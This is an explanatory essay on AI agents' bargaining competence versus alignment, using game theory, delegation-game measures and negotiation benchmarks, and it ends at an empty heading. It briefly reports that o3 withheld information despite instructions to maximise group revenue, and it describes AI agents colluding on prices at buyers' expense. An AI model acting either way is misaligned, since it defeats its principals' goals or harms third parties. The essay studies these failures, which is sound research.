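# Bargaining and negotiation competence of AI agents as distinct from value alignment

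## What is bargaining, and what does an agent need to be good at it?

Bargaining is the process by which parties who could all gain from an agreement try to settle its terms. In wage talks, house sales and flea-market haggling, everyone involved would like some agreement, but they disagree about which one. The mathematician John Nash formalized the problem in 1950, and economists have worked on it ever since. More recently, people have begun to have AI agents bargain for them. These agents are software built on language models (systems that learn from large bodies of text to follow instructions and write replies), and they can take actions as well as talk.

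A bargaining agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal. It is aligned to the degree that its goals match the principal's. Bargaining competence is the ability to reach agreements that serve one's goals, whatever those goals are. Even a fully aligned agent can pay too much, or lose a sale that both sides would have welcomed.

### A seller at 40 and a buyer at 70

Suppose a seller would accept 40 dollars or more for a bicycle, and a buyer would pay up to 70. These limits are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept rather than walk away. If they don't reach a deal, the seller keeps the bicycle and the buyer keeps the money. This outcome is the disagreement point, and the reservation values depend on it. For example, if a neighbour had already offered the seller 50 dollars, the seller would no longer accept 40.

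If the seller's reservation value is 40 and the buyer's is 70, any price strictly between them leaves both better off than no sale. At 55 each gains 15, and at 65 the seller gains 25 and the buyer 5. Either way the gains total 30, which is the surplus. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of language models as buyers and sellers, also counts a deal as creating the whole gap between the two reservation values and a failed negotiation as creating nothing, with the price determining only how the surplus is split.

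An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Every price from 40 to 70 qualifies, because a dollar more for the seller is a dollar less for the buyer. The criterion therefore rules out walking away without a sale, but it gives no basis for choosing between 41 and 69. There are rules for making that choice, but they conflict with one another.

Game theorists call a situation like this a mixed-motive game, since the parties' interests partly agree (both want a sale) and partly conflict (over the price). *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places such games in the broad range between pure common interest, where whatever helps one party helps the others, and pure conflict, where one party's gain is always another's loss. Pure conflict is rare. If two players have two options each and only their rankings of the outcomes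 matter, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Yet the famous successes of game-playing AI came in chess, Go and two-player poker, which are games of pure conflict and give the players nothing to bargain over.

### Four tests of competence

An agent has to do four things well in a sale like this, and it can be good at one but bad at another.

An agent has to close a deal when surplus exists, and recent agents mostly do. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put 13 language models through 1,800 price negotiations each against a simulated counterpart. Twelve closed more than 90% of the possible deals, while GPT-4o-mini, a small and older model, closed 52%. An agent also has to be quick if waiting costs money. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), pairs of agents in which the buyer moved first agreed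 98.4% of the time and realised 94.8% of the available surplus. But they took about three rounds where an ideal bargainer would have needed one, and after the study subtracted the cost of the delay, only 66.7% of the surplus was left.

An agent also has to refuse a deal when there is no surplus. If the seller needs at least 70 and the buyer can pay at most 40, every price hurts at least one of them, and at 55 both lose 15, so the right result is no deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) gives an agent negative utility for accepting a price beyond its own limit. A plain count of deals would reward bad ones, so Zhang and colleagues score feasible and infeasible negotiations separately and call the ability to walk away "exit discipline". Their agents did well on this measure. Only one of the 13 ever closed an infeasible deal, at a rate that works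 out to one negotiation in 600. During a negotiation, however, an agent cannot tell whether a deal is feasible, because neither side knows the other's limit, and a buyer who could pay 70 may talk just like one who can pay only 40.

Bargaining over price alone misses gains that the parties could find by also negotiating the delivery date. The limits of 40 and 70 were for delivery in two weeks. For delivery today, the buyer would pay up to 12 more for the bicycle, and the seller would need 4 more to cover the extra trouble. For delivery in one week, those amounts are 6 and 2.

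| Delivery | Seller's minimum | Buyer's maximum | Surplus | Price at an even split | Gain to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In two weeks | 40 | 70 | 30 | 55 | 15 |
| In one week | 42 | 76 | 34 | 59 | 17 |
| Today | 44 | 82 | 38 | 63 | 19 |

When price was the only issue, any change to the sale at 55 with delivery in two weeks would have made one party worse off. Once the delivery date is also negotiable, that sale is no longer Pareto-optimal, because both parties prefer delivery today at 63. Delivery today is worth 12 more to the buyer and costs the seller 4 more, so raising the price by 8 leaves each of them better off by 4.

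*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, in which the buyer's gain is *V* − *p* + *b*(*t*) and the seller's is *p* − *C* + *s*(*t*). Here *V* is what the item is worth to the buyer on the basic terms, *C* is what it costs the seller to part with it, *p* is the price, and *b*(*t*) and *s*(*t*) are what the other terms *t* add to or subtract from each side's gain. The price cancels when the two gains are added, leaving *V* − *C* + *b*(*t*) + *s*(*t*). Changing the price therefore only moves surplus between the parties, while changing the other terms can create it, and the best terms are those with the largest combined value, *b*(*t*) + *s*(*t*). Same-day delivery is worth 12 to the buyer and costs the seller 4, so its combined value is 8. If it had cost the seller 15, the slow date would have been the efficient one even though the buyer disliked it, and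 a good buyer's agent would have accepted that date and asked for a lower price.

When values rise or fall steadily along a term, as they do here, the efficient contract is at one end of the range. Meeting halfway on the date feels fair but wastes 4 in total value. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, measure efficiency as the total value the parties achieved divided by the maximum possible. Counting gains over no deal, the halfway contract scores 34/38, or 89%, and the slow contract scores 79%. Finding the efficient contract takes some knowledge of what the other side cares about, and agents often lack it or fail to use it. Liu and colleagues report that leading models agreed readily, but to contracts that left shared value unclaimed. The strongest model scored 42.3 out of 100 on a scale that weights high-value agreements heavily.

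Finally, the agent has to secure a share of the surplus for its principal. At a price *p* between a seller's limit *s* and a buyer's limit *b*, the seller's share is (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*) and the buyer's is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*). In the bicycle example, a price of 65 gives the seller 83% and the buyer 17%. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested differed in the share they captured, even when they closed nearly the same proportion of feasible deals. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% and captured 52% of the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and captured 69%. On the bicycle, that is a difference of about five dollars, which matters to the principal even if an onlooker has no particular reason to care who gets it.

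Demanding a larger share of the gains from a deal tends to make a deal less likely. An agent's expected gain is the probability of a deal multiplied by the gain when a deal happens. Suppose a seller's minimum price is 40. An agent that holds out for 65 and closes half its sales gains 12.50 on average, while one that settles for 55 and closes 95% gains 14.25. Different odds can reverse the ranking, so toughness alone doesn't show whether an agent is competent.

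### What a language-model agent does in a negotiation

Before the talks, the agent receives written instructions covering what its principal wants, the reservation value and perhaps some advice on manner. It then takes turns with the other side. In the set-up of Zhang and colleagues, the agent writes a free-text message each turn and makes a formal move, which is to offer a price, accept the last offer or reject it. The agent can use the message to plead, explain or bluff, but only the formal move is binding. In more complex settings, such as that of Liu and colleagues, the formal move is to propose a whole contract with a price, a delivery time and a returns policy, and the two sides have a deal once both have proposed the same contract.

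Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) followed these steps with real belongings. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they would sell, what they might buy, and the prices and negotiating style they wanted. Each employee's answers went into the instructions for that person's agent. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed sales in a chat channel without asking the employees for approval. Afterwards, the employees met and handed over the goods.

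One of the exchanges concerned a folding bicycle in need of repair. The seller's agent suggested around $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, the seller's agent proposed splitting the difference at $65, and the buyer's agent accepted. Nobody can tell from the exchange whether this was a good deal for either principal, because it gives neither party's reservation value. The buyer's agent had, however, announced in its advertisement that it had up to $100 to spend, which most buyers would not reveal. Researchers who want to measure more than the deal rate therefore tend to assign the reservation values themselves.

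### The capabilities behind the results

Dafoe and colleagues proposed a research field, cooperative AI, on how people and machines can find ways to improve their joint welfare. They group the capabilities this requires under four headings, each with a job to do in bargaining:

- Understanding is the ability to predict what others will do, and to take account of the beliefs and preferences behind it. It lets the seller's agent work out that the buyer would go well past 55 and is in a hurry.
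- Communication lets the parties share what they could not easily infer, such as the value of delivery today. Where interests conflict it also gives them a way to mislead, so each has reason to discount what it hears.
- Commitment is the ability to make promises and threats that the other side has good reason to believe. Without it, a buyer will hesitate to pay today for a bicycle that arrives in two weeks.
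- Institutions are the rules, norms and organisations around the talks. Consumer protection law and credit cards make it safer to buy from a stranger, and a trading platform fixes what counts as an offer.

Understanding and communication are mostly skills of the agent, while institutions are part of its environment. Commitment often depends on institutions, as when a contract binds because a court will enforce it. In *Project Deal*, the agents didn't have to assess whether the other side would deliver, because Anthropic had promised participants that the exchanges would go ahead. A good result in an experiment therefore depends partly on the setting, and the same agent might do worse in a market without such a promise.

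The list deliberately omits good goals. Dafoe and colleagues take the agents' basic preferences as given. They describe alignment as a "vertical" problem, between a principal and its own machine, and cooperation as a "horizontal" one, between several principals whose preferences all count. They argue that work on the vertical problem has given relatively little attention to bargaining, trust and commitment. Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one. In the bicycle example, a perfectly aligned seller's agent wants a price near 70 and a perfectly aligned buyer's agent wants one near 40, so the two agents still have to agree on a price for the sale to happen.

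### Bargaining failure among multi-agent risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) identifies three failure modes for groups of AI agents. One is miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In one of the paper's experiments, two models had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle, one trained on the American convention of pulling over to the right and the other on the Indian convention of pulling to the left. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models had nothing to bargain over, since both had the same goal of letting the vehicle through.

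In Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy, bargaining failure is a type of conflict, which is the failure of agents with different goals to cooperate. They apply the term to any outcome of a mixed-motive game that is not Pareto-optimal, so it covers wars and lawsuits, a bicycle that goes unsold when the seller would take 40 and the buyer would pay 70, and even a friendly sale at 55 when a different delivery date would have suited both better. A sale at 41 on the best delivery terms then available is not conflict, because no alternative would suit both parties better, even though the price is poor for the seller. An agent can therefore get its principal a very poor share without any conflict. The term also excludes simple blunders, such as paying 80 for something worth 40 to the principal. The taxonomy lists incompetence as a risk factor, a condition that makes failures more likely, and not as a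 failure mode.

Collusion is cooperation that ought not to happen. If two sellers' agents agree not to sell below 65, they have bargained successfully with each other at the buyer's expense, using the same skills they would need to close an honest sale.

Two of the seven risk factors that Hammond and colleagues list bear most directly on bargaining: information asymmetries, where one party knows something the other does not, and problems of commitment and trust. They expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others. They do not predict the same for conflict, because agents would still have incentives to act against the outcome that is best for everyone, and they warn that greater capability may even make conflict worse.

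## How can bargaining competence be separated from having the right goals?

Suppose an agent sells its principal's bicycle for 45 dollars to a buyer who would have paid 70. The agent may have wanted a high price and bargained badly, or it may have bargained well for something the principal never asked for, such as a quick sale. The price is the same either way, but the fix differs, because practice at bargaining does not correct a wrong goal. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, built a mathematical model that separates the two explanations.

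### One set of moves, two sets of payoffs

A delegation game has several principals, each with one agent, and only the agents make moves. Each combination of moves leads to an outcome, and each agent and principal has a payoff that describes how much they want that outcome. The moves and the agents' payoffs form the agent game, while the same moves with the principals' payoffs form the principal game. The final measure of success is the principals' welfare, which here means their average payoff.

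The model assumes that principals delegate fully, but people often prefer not to. In the negotiation experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 participants preferred an AI adviser, although they earned most with an autonomous delegate. The model also treats each principal's agent as given, so it leaves out the possibility that a principal might gain by choosing an agent whose goals differ from the principal's.

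The paper's example has two self-driving cars, each choosing between a motorway (A) and a beachfront road (B). A car alone on its road gets 6 on A or 2 on B. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on A or by 2 on B. In the paper, the passengers' preferences differ from their cars'. Suppose instead that they match, so that the passengers' game and the cars' game have the same payoffs and wrong goals cannot be the problem. Each cell below lists the first car's payoff first.

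| | Second car on A | Second car on B |
|---|---|---|
| First car on A | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First car on B | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better by taking A, getting 3 instead of 2 if the other takes A, and 6 instead of 0 if the other takes B. So both take A and each passenger gets 3. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own alone. But the passengers would average 4 if one car took A and the other took B.

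### The four measures

Individual alignment (IA) compares an agent's preferences with those of its own principal. The same preferences can appear on many scales, since a car with payoffs of 60, 30, 20 and 0 wants the same things as one with 6, 3, 2 and 0. The first step is therefore to rescale, by subtracting a midpoint and dividing by the size of what remains. The payoffs 6, 3, 2 and 0 become 1, 0, −1/3 and −1. Then

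IA = 1 − ½ · *d*(*p*, *a*),

where *p* and *a* are the rescaled payoffs of the principal and the agent, and *d* is the distance between them. Identical preferences are at distance 0 and score 1, while exact opposites are at distance 2 and score 0. For its worked example the paper takes *d* to be the largest gap in any outcome, which keeps the numbers simple. Both cars score 1 here. In the original version one passenger would rather drive along the beach, and that passenger's car scores 1/3.

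Individual capability (IC) is about how well an agent replies to what the others do, whatever its own goal happens to be:

IC = (*g* − *l*)/(*h* − *l*).

Here *g* is what the agent gets, and *h* and *l* are the most and the least it could have got given the others' moves. When both cars are on A, each gets 3 and would have got 2 by switching, so each scores 1. A car that chose its road by coin toss would get 2.5 on average against a car on A, and would score ½.

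Collective alignment (CA) compares the agents' preferences with one another:

CA = 1 − Σ *w*ᵢ · *d*(*ā*, *a*ᵢ).

In this formula, *a*ᵢ is agent *i*'s rescaled payoffs, *w*ᵢ is its share of the agents' total stakes, and *ā* is the weighted average of all the agents' rescaled payoffs. One can think of *ā* as the preferences of an imaginary agent that cares only about the group. The further the real agents are from *ā*, the lower CA is. Each car is 2/3 away from *ā* because each would much rather be the one on A when they split up, so CA is 1/3.

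Collective capability (CC) is the part of the loss from self-interest that the agents manage to avoid. For agents that reply perfectly,

CC = (*W* − *N*)/(*M* − *N*),

where *W* is the average payoff they achieve, *M* is the highest possible average and *N* is the average in the worst Nash equilibrium. For the cars, *N* is 3 and *M* is 4. If both always take A they score 0, and if they split up on every second trip they average 3.5 and score ½. Agents that reply imperfectly may settle into something worse than any Nash equilibrium. For them the numerator becomes *W* − *L*, where *L* is the lowest average they could settle into given their individual capability. The measure does not depend on how the agents cooperate, whether through promises, talk, norms or institutions.

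The two cars stuck on the motorway therefore score 1 for individual alignment, 1 for individual capability, 1/3 for collective alignment and 0 for collective capability. Each car is perfectly aligned with its own passenger but poorly aligned with the other car.

### What the cars have to bargain over

Sourbut and colleagues' game has no payments. Without payments or turn-taking, the congested motorway is Pareto-optimal, because moving one car to B would raise the average payoff but lower that car's payoff from 3 to 2. In that case, there is no mutually beneficial agreement that the cars failed to reach.

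Suppose the car on A pays the car on B an amount *t*. The car on A ends up with 6 − *t* and the car on B with 2 + *t*. Each needs at least the 3 it would get without a deal, so *t* must be between 1 and 3. The payment only divides the surplus of 2, as the price did with the bicycle.

The agents have to bargain over the size of the payment, and as with the price of the bicycle, perfectly aligned agents will have conflicting aims. With a payment of 2, each car ends up with 4 whichever road it takes. With a payment of 1.5, the car on A ends up with 4.5 and the car on B with 3.5, so the agents also have to agree on which car takes which road. If they can't agree, both cars will take A as before, although any payment between 1 and 3 would have been better for everyone.

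### Good goals can go with any level of skill

Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures can vary independently. If any three are held fixed, then for every value from 0 to 1 there is a game in which the fourth takes that value. Capability can change while the game stays the same because it describes how the agents play. The proof varies individual alignment by changing only the principals' payoffs. It varies collective alignment by changing the agents' payoffs, then adjusting each principal's payoffs to keep them the same distance from its agent's.

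Because the measures were required in advance to be independent, the result shows that goals and competence can be separated in principle, but not that they vary independently in the agents people build, where the same training may affect both. There is some evidence that, in practice, models can be similar in one kind of competence and differ in another. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different providers have become alike in competitive games but still differ in cooperative ones, although it ran only one trial per condition on the newest models.

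According to two of the paper's lemmas, principals can lose nearly everything even when each agent is perfectly aligned and responds optimally to the other. One lemma uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 99 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 100 and leaves the other with 0. Whatever the other does, a player gets 1 more by defecting, so both defect and each gets 1 instead of 99. Making the gain from defecting smaller brings the loss as close as one likes to the whole range of payoffs.

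The same problem arises in the Traveller's Dilemma, where the agents want almost the same thing, so it can't be blamed on a clash of interests that lets a lone defector gain at the other's expense. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives a version in which two AI agents each supply one part of a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus 4 if it chose the lower number or 2 if both chose the same.

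If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, and the other then does best by dropping to 5. This undercutting continues until both choose 0, the only equilibrium, where each gets 2. If the scale runs to 100 and the bonus stays at 4, the agents' interests are closer still, because the bonus is smaller relative to the quality they share. But the same undercutting now reduces each agent's payoff from 102 to 2, and the loss grows from 70% to 97% of the range of payoffs.

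Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the players could be two agents, each perfectly aligned with one of two groups of people whose objectives differ slightly. The disaster could then happen even though neither agent is misaligned and the groups have no serious disagreement.

### A bound on the principals' losses

The paper's main theorem combines the measures. The principals' loss is the gap between the highest average payoff they could have had and the one they get, and

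loss ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ *S*ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + *r*[(*N* − *L*) + (1 − CC)(*M* − *N*)] + *R*.

The sum covers misalignment between principals and their agents. In it, *n* is the number of principals, *S*ᵢ is the size of principal *i*'s stakes, and *K* is a constant that depends on how one measures distance. The square brackets contain the losses from the agents' play: *N* − *L* is the loss from poor individual replies, and (1 − CC)(*M* − *N*) is the loss from failing to work together. The factor *r* converts the agents' units into the principals', and *R* corrects for conversion rates that differ between pairs.

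For the two cars, individual alignment and individual capability are perfect and the units are the same, so the bound reduces to 1 − CC, where CC is collective capability. When both cars take A, CC is 0 and the bound is 1, which is exactly what each passenger loses on average, so the whole loss comes from a lack of collective capability.

A separate bound covers collective alignment (CA). The passengers would average 6 if both could have the motorway to themselves, but no possible outcome averages more than 4. The paper proves that this kind of gap is at most (*K*/*n*) Σ *S*ᵢ(1 − CA), where *S*ᵢ is now the size of each agent's stakes. For the cars, the bound is 2, which again equals the actual gap. Even the most skilled bargaining can only raise the average from 3 to 4.

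These are worst-case guarantees, so principals can do better than the bounds through luck. They can also do badly because of very small errors. Sourbut and colleagues construct games in which agents reach the best outcome if they reply perfectly but can get stuck near the worst one if their replies fall slightly short.

Sourbut and colleagues simulated random games with about ten outcomes each to see how the measures behave outside the worst case. They varied one measure at a time, held the others at 0.9, and averaged the principals' payoffs over the outcomes consistent with those scores. The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attributed to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. Low collective alignment also limited the principals' payoffs when everything else was close to ideal. Payoffs depended on each measure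 in broadly the same way in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, though the bounds were looser.

These simulations don't show that alignment matters more than competence in real negotiations. No agent reasoned or made an offer, because the researchers assigned the capability scores and looked up the matching outcomes. The simulations also used only ten outcomes, while a contract with five terms and five options for each has 3,125 possible versions, and finding a good one is a large part of negotiating.

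### What perfect scores leave out

Even when individual alignment, individual capability and collective capability are all perfect, the theory guarantees the principals a Pareto-optimal result but not the highest average. Suppose the second passenger is hurrying to a hospital, so everything about the journey matters three times as much to them. Their order of preference is the same as before, so individual alignment is still 1. But the two ways of splitting up are equally good for the cars, which average 4 either way. The passengers get 6 and 6 if the second car takes B, and 2 and 18 if it takes A, which raises their average from 6 to 10. To guarantee the higher average, the agents' stakes would also have to be in the same proportions as the principals'.

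An average also doesn't show who gets what, which is a more serious gap for anyone interested in bargaining. If the cars split up and nobody pays, one passenger gets 6 and the other gets 2. That is the highest possible average, so collective capability is 1. But the passenger with 2 would have had 3 on the congested motorway, so a competent agent would have refused to split up without a payment of at least 1. Collective capability is also the same whether the payment is 1 or 3. Individual capability doesn't solve this problem, because accepting a payment of 1.10 is the best possible reply to a car that will offer no more.

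The four measures therefore capture how well agents create surplus, but they provide very little information about how well an agent claims a share of it for its principal. An evaluation of a bargaining agent needs to report that share too.

### Telling goals from skill in practice

Sourbut and colleagues also tried to estimate the four measures from limited data, and found alignment far easier to infer than capability. Alignment can be inferred by directly comparing everyone's payoffs in a sample of outcomes. Capability depends on what the agents could have done instead, and agents that always play the same way may never reveal it. The researchers had to assume that they could watch the agents acting alone as well as together. This assumption matters in the car example, because a car that takes B as its part of a deal is making the worst possible reply to a car on A, if one ignores the payment.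 Judged from that move alone, its individual capability would be 0.

Payoffs are rarely visible in real negotiations, and without them alignment is hard to infer too. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot separate what an agent wants from how well it plans. The agent that sold the bicycle for 45 might have wanted that result and achieved it, wanted the opposite and planned exactly backwards, or wanted nothing and followed a habit. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because such degenerate explanations are among the simplest. An observer has to add assumptions about the agent's goals or reasoning that the observations cannot supply.

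Researchers who study AI agents can write the goal into the instructions and rerun the same agent under different conditions. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) did both in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks that required information held by other copies. A copy lost nothing by sharing, and all were instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 reached only 17% of what perfect play would have achieved.

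To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95% when software answered all requests and o3 only had to ask for information and submit finished tasks, but 15% when software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 could do the work but withheld information. In the delegation game's terms, that looks more like a failure to adopt the principal's goal than a lack of skill. A small bonus for sharing helped models with this problem, whereas models that struggled with the work itself gained more from explicit instructions.

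However, the separation is not entirely clean. A smaller model, o3-mini, answered 95% of requests in the ordinary runs and reached 50% of perfect play, but only 17% when software made the requests. Automating half of a model's job should not make it do worse, so the automation must have changed something else as well, perhaps by giving the model too many requests to handle. A low score in that condition is therefore weak evidence of unwillingness to share. With real users, bargaining skill must also be separated from knowledge of what the user wants, since an agent may trade well and still know too little about that.

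### Agents with identical goals

If collective alignment is perfect, the agents have nothing to bargain over. This requires identical preferences over outcomes, which Hammond and colleagues distinguish from symmetric preferences. Two agents that each want the same prize for themselves have symmetric preferences but are in conflict, whereas teammates who win or lose together have identical preferences.

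Suppose both cars care only about the passengers' average payoff. Each gets 3 if they take A together, 4 if they split up and 0 if they take B together. Neither wants a payment or minds being the one on B. They can still fail to split up, because each has to choose without knowing what the other will do. If neither has a reason to take a particular role, in equilibrium each takes A with a probability of 80%, and they get 3.2 on average, only slightly more than the 3 they got when each cared only about its own passenger.

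Language models have the same difficulty. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play single-round games without communicating. They scored the results from −1 for the worst joint outcome to +1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium. Several smaller open-weight models did well when the copies had to match, but scored below −0.5 when they had to choose differently, because copies that reason alike tend to make the same choice. The two frontier models in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the equilibrium in nearly every type of game. Agents can also coordinate by converging on a focal point, an option that stands out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models often do this as well as people or better, except where the answer depends on subtle cultural context.

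Communication makes the problem much easier for agents with identical goals. As Hammond and colleagues note, one agent can announce what it will do and the others can follow, since nobody has a reason to lie or deviate. If one car announces that it will take A, the other takes B, and both get 4. When each car cares only about its own passenger, the same announcement doesn't help, because the other car still gets 3 on A and only 2 on B.

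## Why does private information make rational agents miss good deals?

The two cars knew each other's payoffs, but a bargainer's limit is usually private information, known only to that bargainer. Each side also has a reason to misstate its limit, because seeming reluctant gets a seller a higher price and a buyer a lower one. Together, these conditions are enough to make even agents that reason perfectly miss good deals.

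### A single take-it-or-leave-it offer

Suppose the bicycle's seller is moving abroad, so an unsold bicycle is worth nothing to them. The buyer values it at somewhere between 0 and 100 dollars, and the seller considers every amount in that range equally likely. This is the seller's prior, meaning their belief before the negotiation provides any evidence. The seller names one price, and the buyer accepts or rejects it.

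At a price *p*, the buyer accepts with probability 1 − *p*/100, so the seller earns *p*(1 − *p*/100) on average. That is 16 dollars at a price of 20, 25 at 50 and 16 again at 80. The seller earns the most at 50, but half of all buyers refuse that price, although every one of them values the bicycle more than the seller does. The lost sales are the less valuable ones, worth 25 dollars on average, so the expected loss is 12.50 out of a possible 50, or a quarter of the surplus. The seller is still right to ask for 50, because a price of 1 dollar would save nearly every sale but earn only about 1 dollar.

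Lowering the price after a refusal recovers only part of the lost surplus. Suppose the seller can make a second offer, but the delay reduces each side's gain by 20%. If buyers expect the discount, the seller's best plan is to ask for 45 and then 37.50. A buyer who values the bicycle at 75 gains 30 either way, by paying 45 now or by keeping 80% of a gain of 37.50 later. Buyers who value it at more than 75 therefore buy at once, and the others wait. The chance of a sale rises from 50% to 62.5%, but the delay cancels much of the improvement, and 22.5% of the surplus is still lost. The seller's earnings fall from 25 to 22.50 because some buyers who would have paid 50 now wait for the lower price.

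### Uncertainty on both sides

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a game in which neither the buyer nor the seller knows the other's limit. Each writes down a price in secret. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise the seller keeps the item. Suppose each limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, independently of the other.

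If both parties wrote down their true limits, they would make every worthwhile trade. But suppose the buyer writes their true limit and the seller's limit is 40. If the seller also wrote 40, the seller would sell 60% of the time at an average price of 55, for an expected gain of 9. If the seller wrote 60 instead, the seller would sell only 40% of the time, but at an average price of 70, for an expected gain of 12. The buyer has the same kind of reason to bid low.

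When each party allows for the other's exaggeration, in one Nash equilibrium the seller asks for ⅔*c* + 25 and the buyer bids ⅔*v* + 8.33, where *c* and *v* are their true limits. A seller with a limit of 40 asks for 51.67. A buyer with a limit of 70 bids 55, and they trade at 53.33. A buyer with a limit of 60 bids only 48.33, so there is no sale, and the parties lose a surplus of 20.

In general, the parties trade only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 25. Seven in 16 worthwhile sales fail, but these are the ones that would have gained the parties the least. On a scale from 0 to 1, the expected surplus is 9/64, or 84% of the possible 1/6.

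Anyone who knows the two formulas can work back from the failed bids of 51.67 and 48.33 to the limits of 40 and 60, and see that a deal was possible. The parties must still walk away, since they would have had less reason to bid as they did if they had expected to reopen the talks. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in their survey of the theory, *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, regard this requirement as a weakness of such models, because real bargainers may be unable to walk away from a gain they can both see.

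The game also has much worse equilibria. If the seller always asks for 100 and the buyer always bids 0, neither can gain by changing alone, and they never trade. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes infinitely many equilibria, with efficiencies from 84% down to zero. People seem to avoid the bad ones. In the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, participants captured a large part of the gains and bid roughly as the two formulas predict.

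### No bargaining procedure avoids the loss

Perhaps a cleverer procedure would save the lost deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none can. They considered one seller, one buyer and one indivisible item. Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain. Their limits are independent, each can fall anywhere within some range, and the two ranges overlap, so neither party can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile. Under these conditions, no procedure can have all four of these properties:

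- The item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Each party does best by being honest if the other is honest.
- Neither party, knowing its own limit, expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider puts in money.

A result about procedures with the second property also covers ordinary haggling, even though people are seldom honest when they haggle. Suppose a mediator asks both parties for their limits in confidence and then haggles for each as that party would have done. Lying to the mediator would be pointless, because each party's strategy was already the best one for its true limit. Any equilibrium of any form of haggling can therefore be matched by an honest procedure with the same results, so any bound on what honest procedures can achieve also applies to haggling.

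The theorem holds because giving both parties a reason to be honest takes more money than the sale creates. A party has no reason to lie if its report affects only whether the sale happens, not the price it pays or receives. One way to arrange this is to charge the buyer the seller's limit and pay the seller the buyer's limit. If the seller's limit is 40 and the buyer's is 70, the buyer pays 40 and the seller receives 70, so each gains 30. The sale creates only 30, so someone else has to supply the other 30.

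An entry fee cannot cover the shortfall. A seller with a limit of 100 or a buyer with a limit of 0 cannot gain and would refuse to pay, and the organiser cannot tell who could afford more. Other payment rules don't help, because every efficient procedure in which the parties report honestly gives a party the same expected gain, apart from a fixed sum. When limits run from 0 to 100, the smallest sufficient subsidy averages 16.67 dollars per negotiation, which equals the average gain from trade across all negotiations.

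Myerson and Satterthwaite also calculated the largest expected gain that any procedure can achieve without a subsidy. For these evenly spread limits it is 9/64, the same as in Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium. A missed deal is therefore weak evidence of incompetence. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* cites the theorem as context for its finding that even the strongest agents left some gains unrealised. But this maximum applies when both sides respond optimally to each other, so an agent can exceed it against a simulated counterpart that bargains less shrewdly.

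### Where the theorem does not apply

If everyone knows that the seller's limit is below 50 and the buyer's is above 50, the parties can always trade at 50. A fixed price can also work when only a few limits are possible. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's limit is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so a price of 2 produces a sale exactly when the buyer's limit is above the seller's. But if there is even a small chance of limits in between, the parties will again miss some good deals.

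An outsider could pay the subsidy, but a broker who wants a profit takes money out of the trade instead. When limits range from 0 to 100, a broker who maximizes profit allows a sale only if the buyer's limit is at least 50 above the seller's, so three quarters of the worthwhile sales fail.

Ausubel and colleagues list further exceptions. Efficient trade may be possible when the parties' limits are correlated, and the loss shrinks quickly as more buyers and sellers join the market. Two partners who share an asset can also divide it efficiently if neither owns too much (no more than 79% in the evenly spread case). Neither partner knows who will buy the other out, so neither knows whether to overstate or understate the asset's value. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade is also possible if the parties dislike risk enough.

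Private information can block even more deals when it also affects what the item is worth to the other side. Suppose only the seller knows the bicycle's condition, and the bicycle is always worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer as to the seller. Every sale would then create value. But if the seller's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, a buyer who offers 60 gets a bicycle only from sellers with limits up to 60. On average, those bicycles are worth 30 to their sellers and 45 to the buyer, so the buyer loses 15. The buyer also loses on average at every other price, and no other bargaining procedure does better, so there is no trade.

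### What modelling the other side requires

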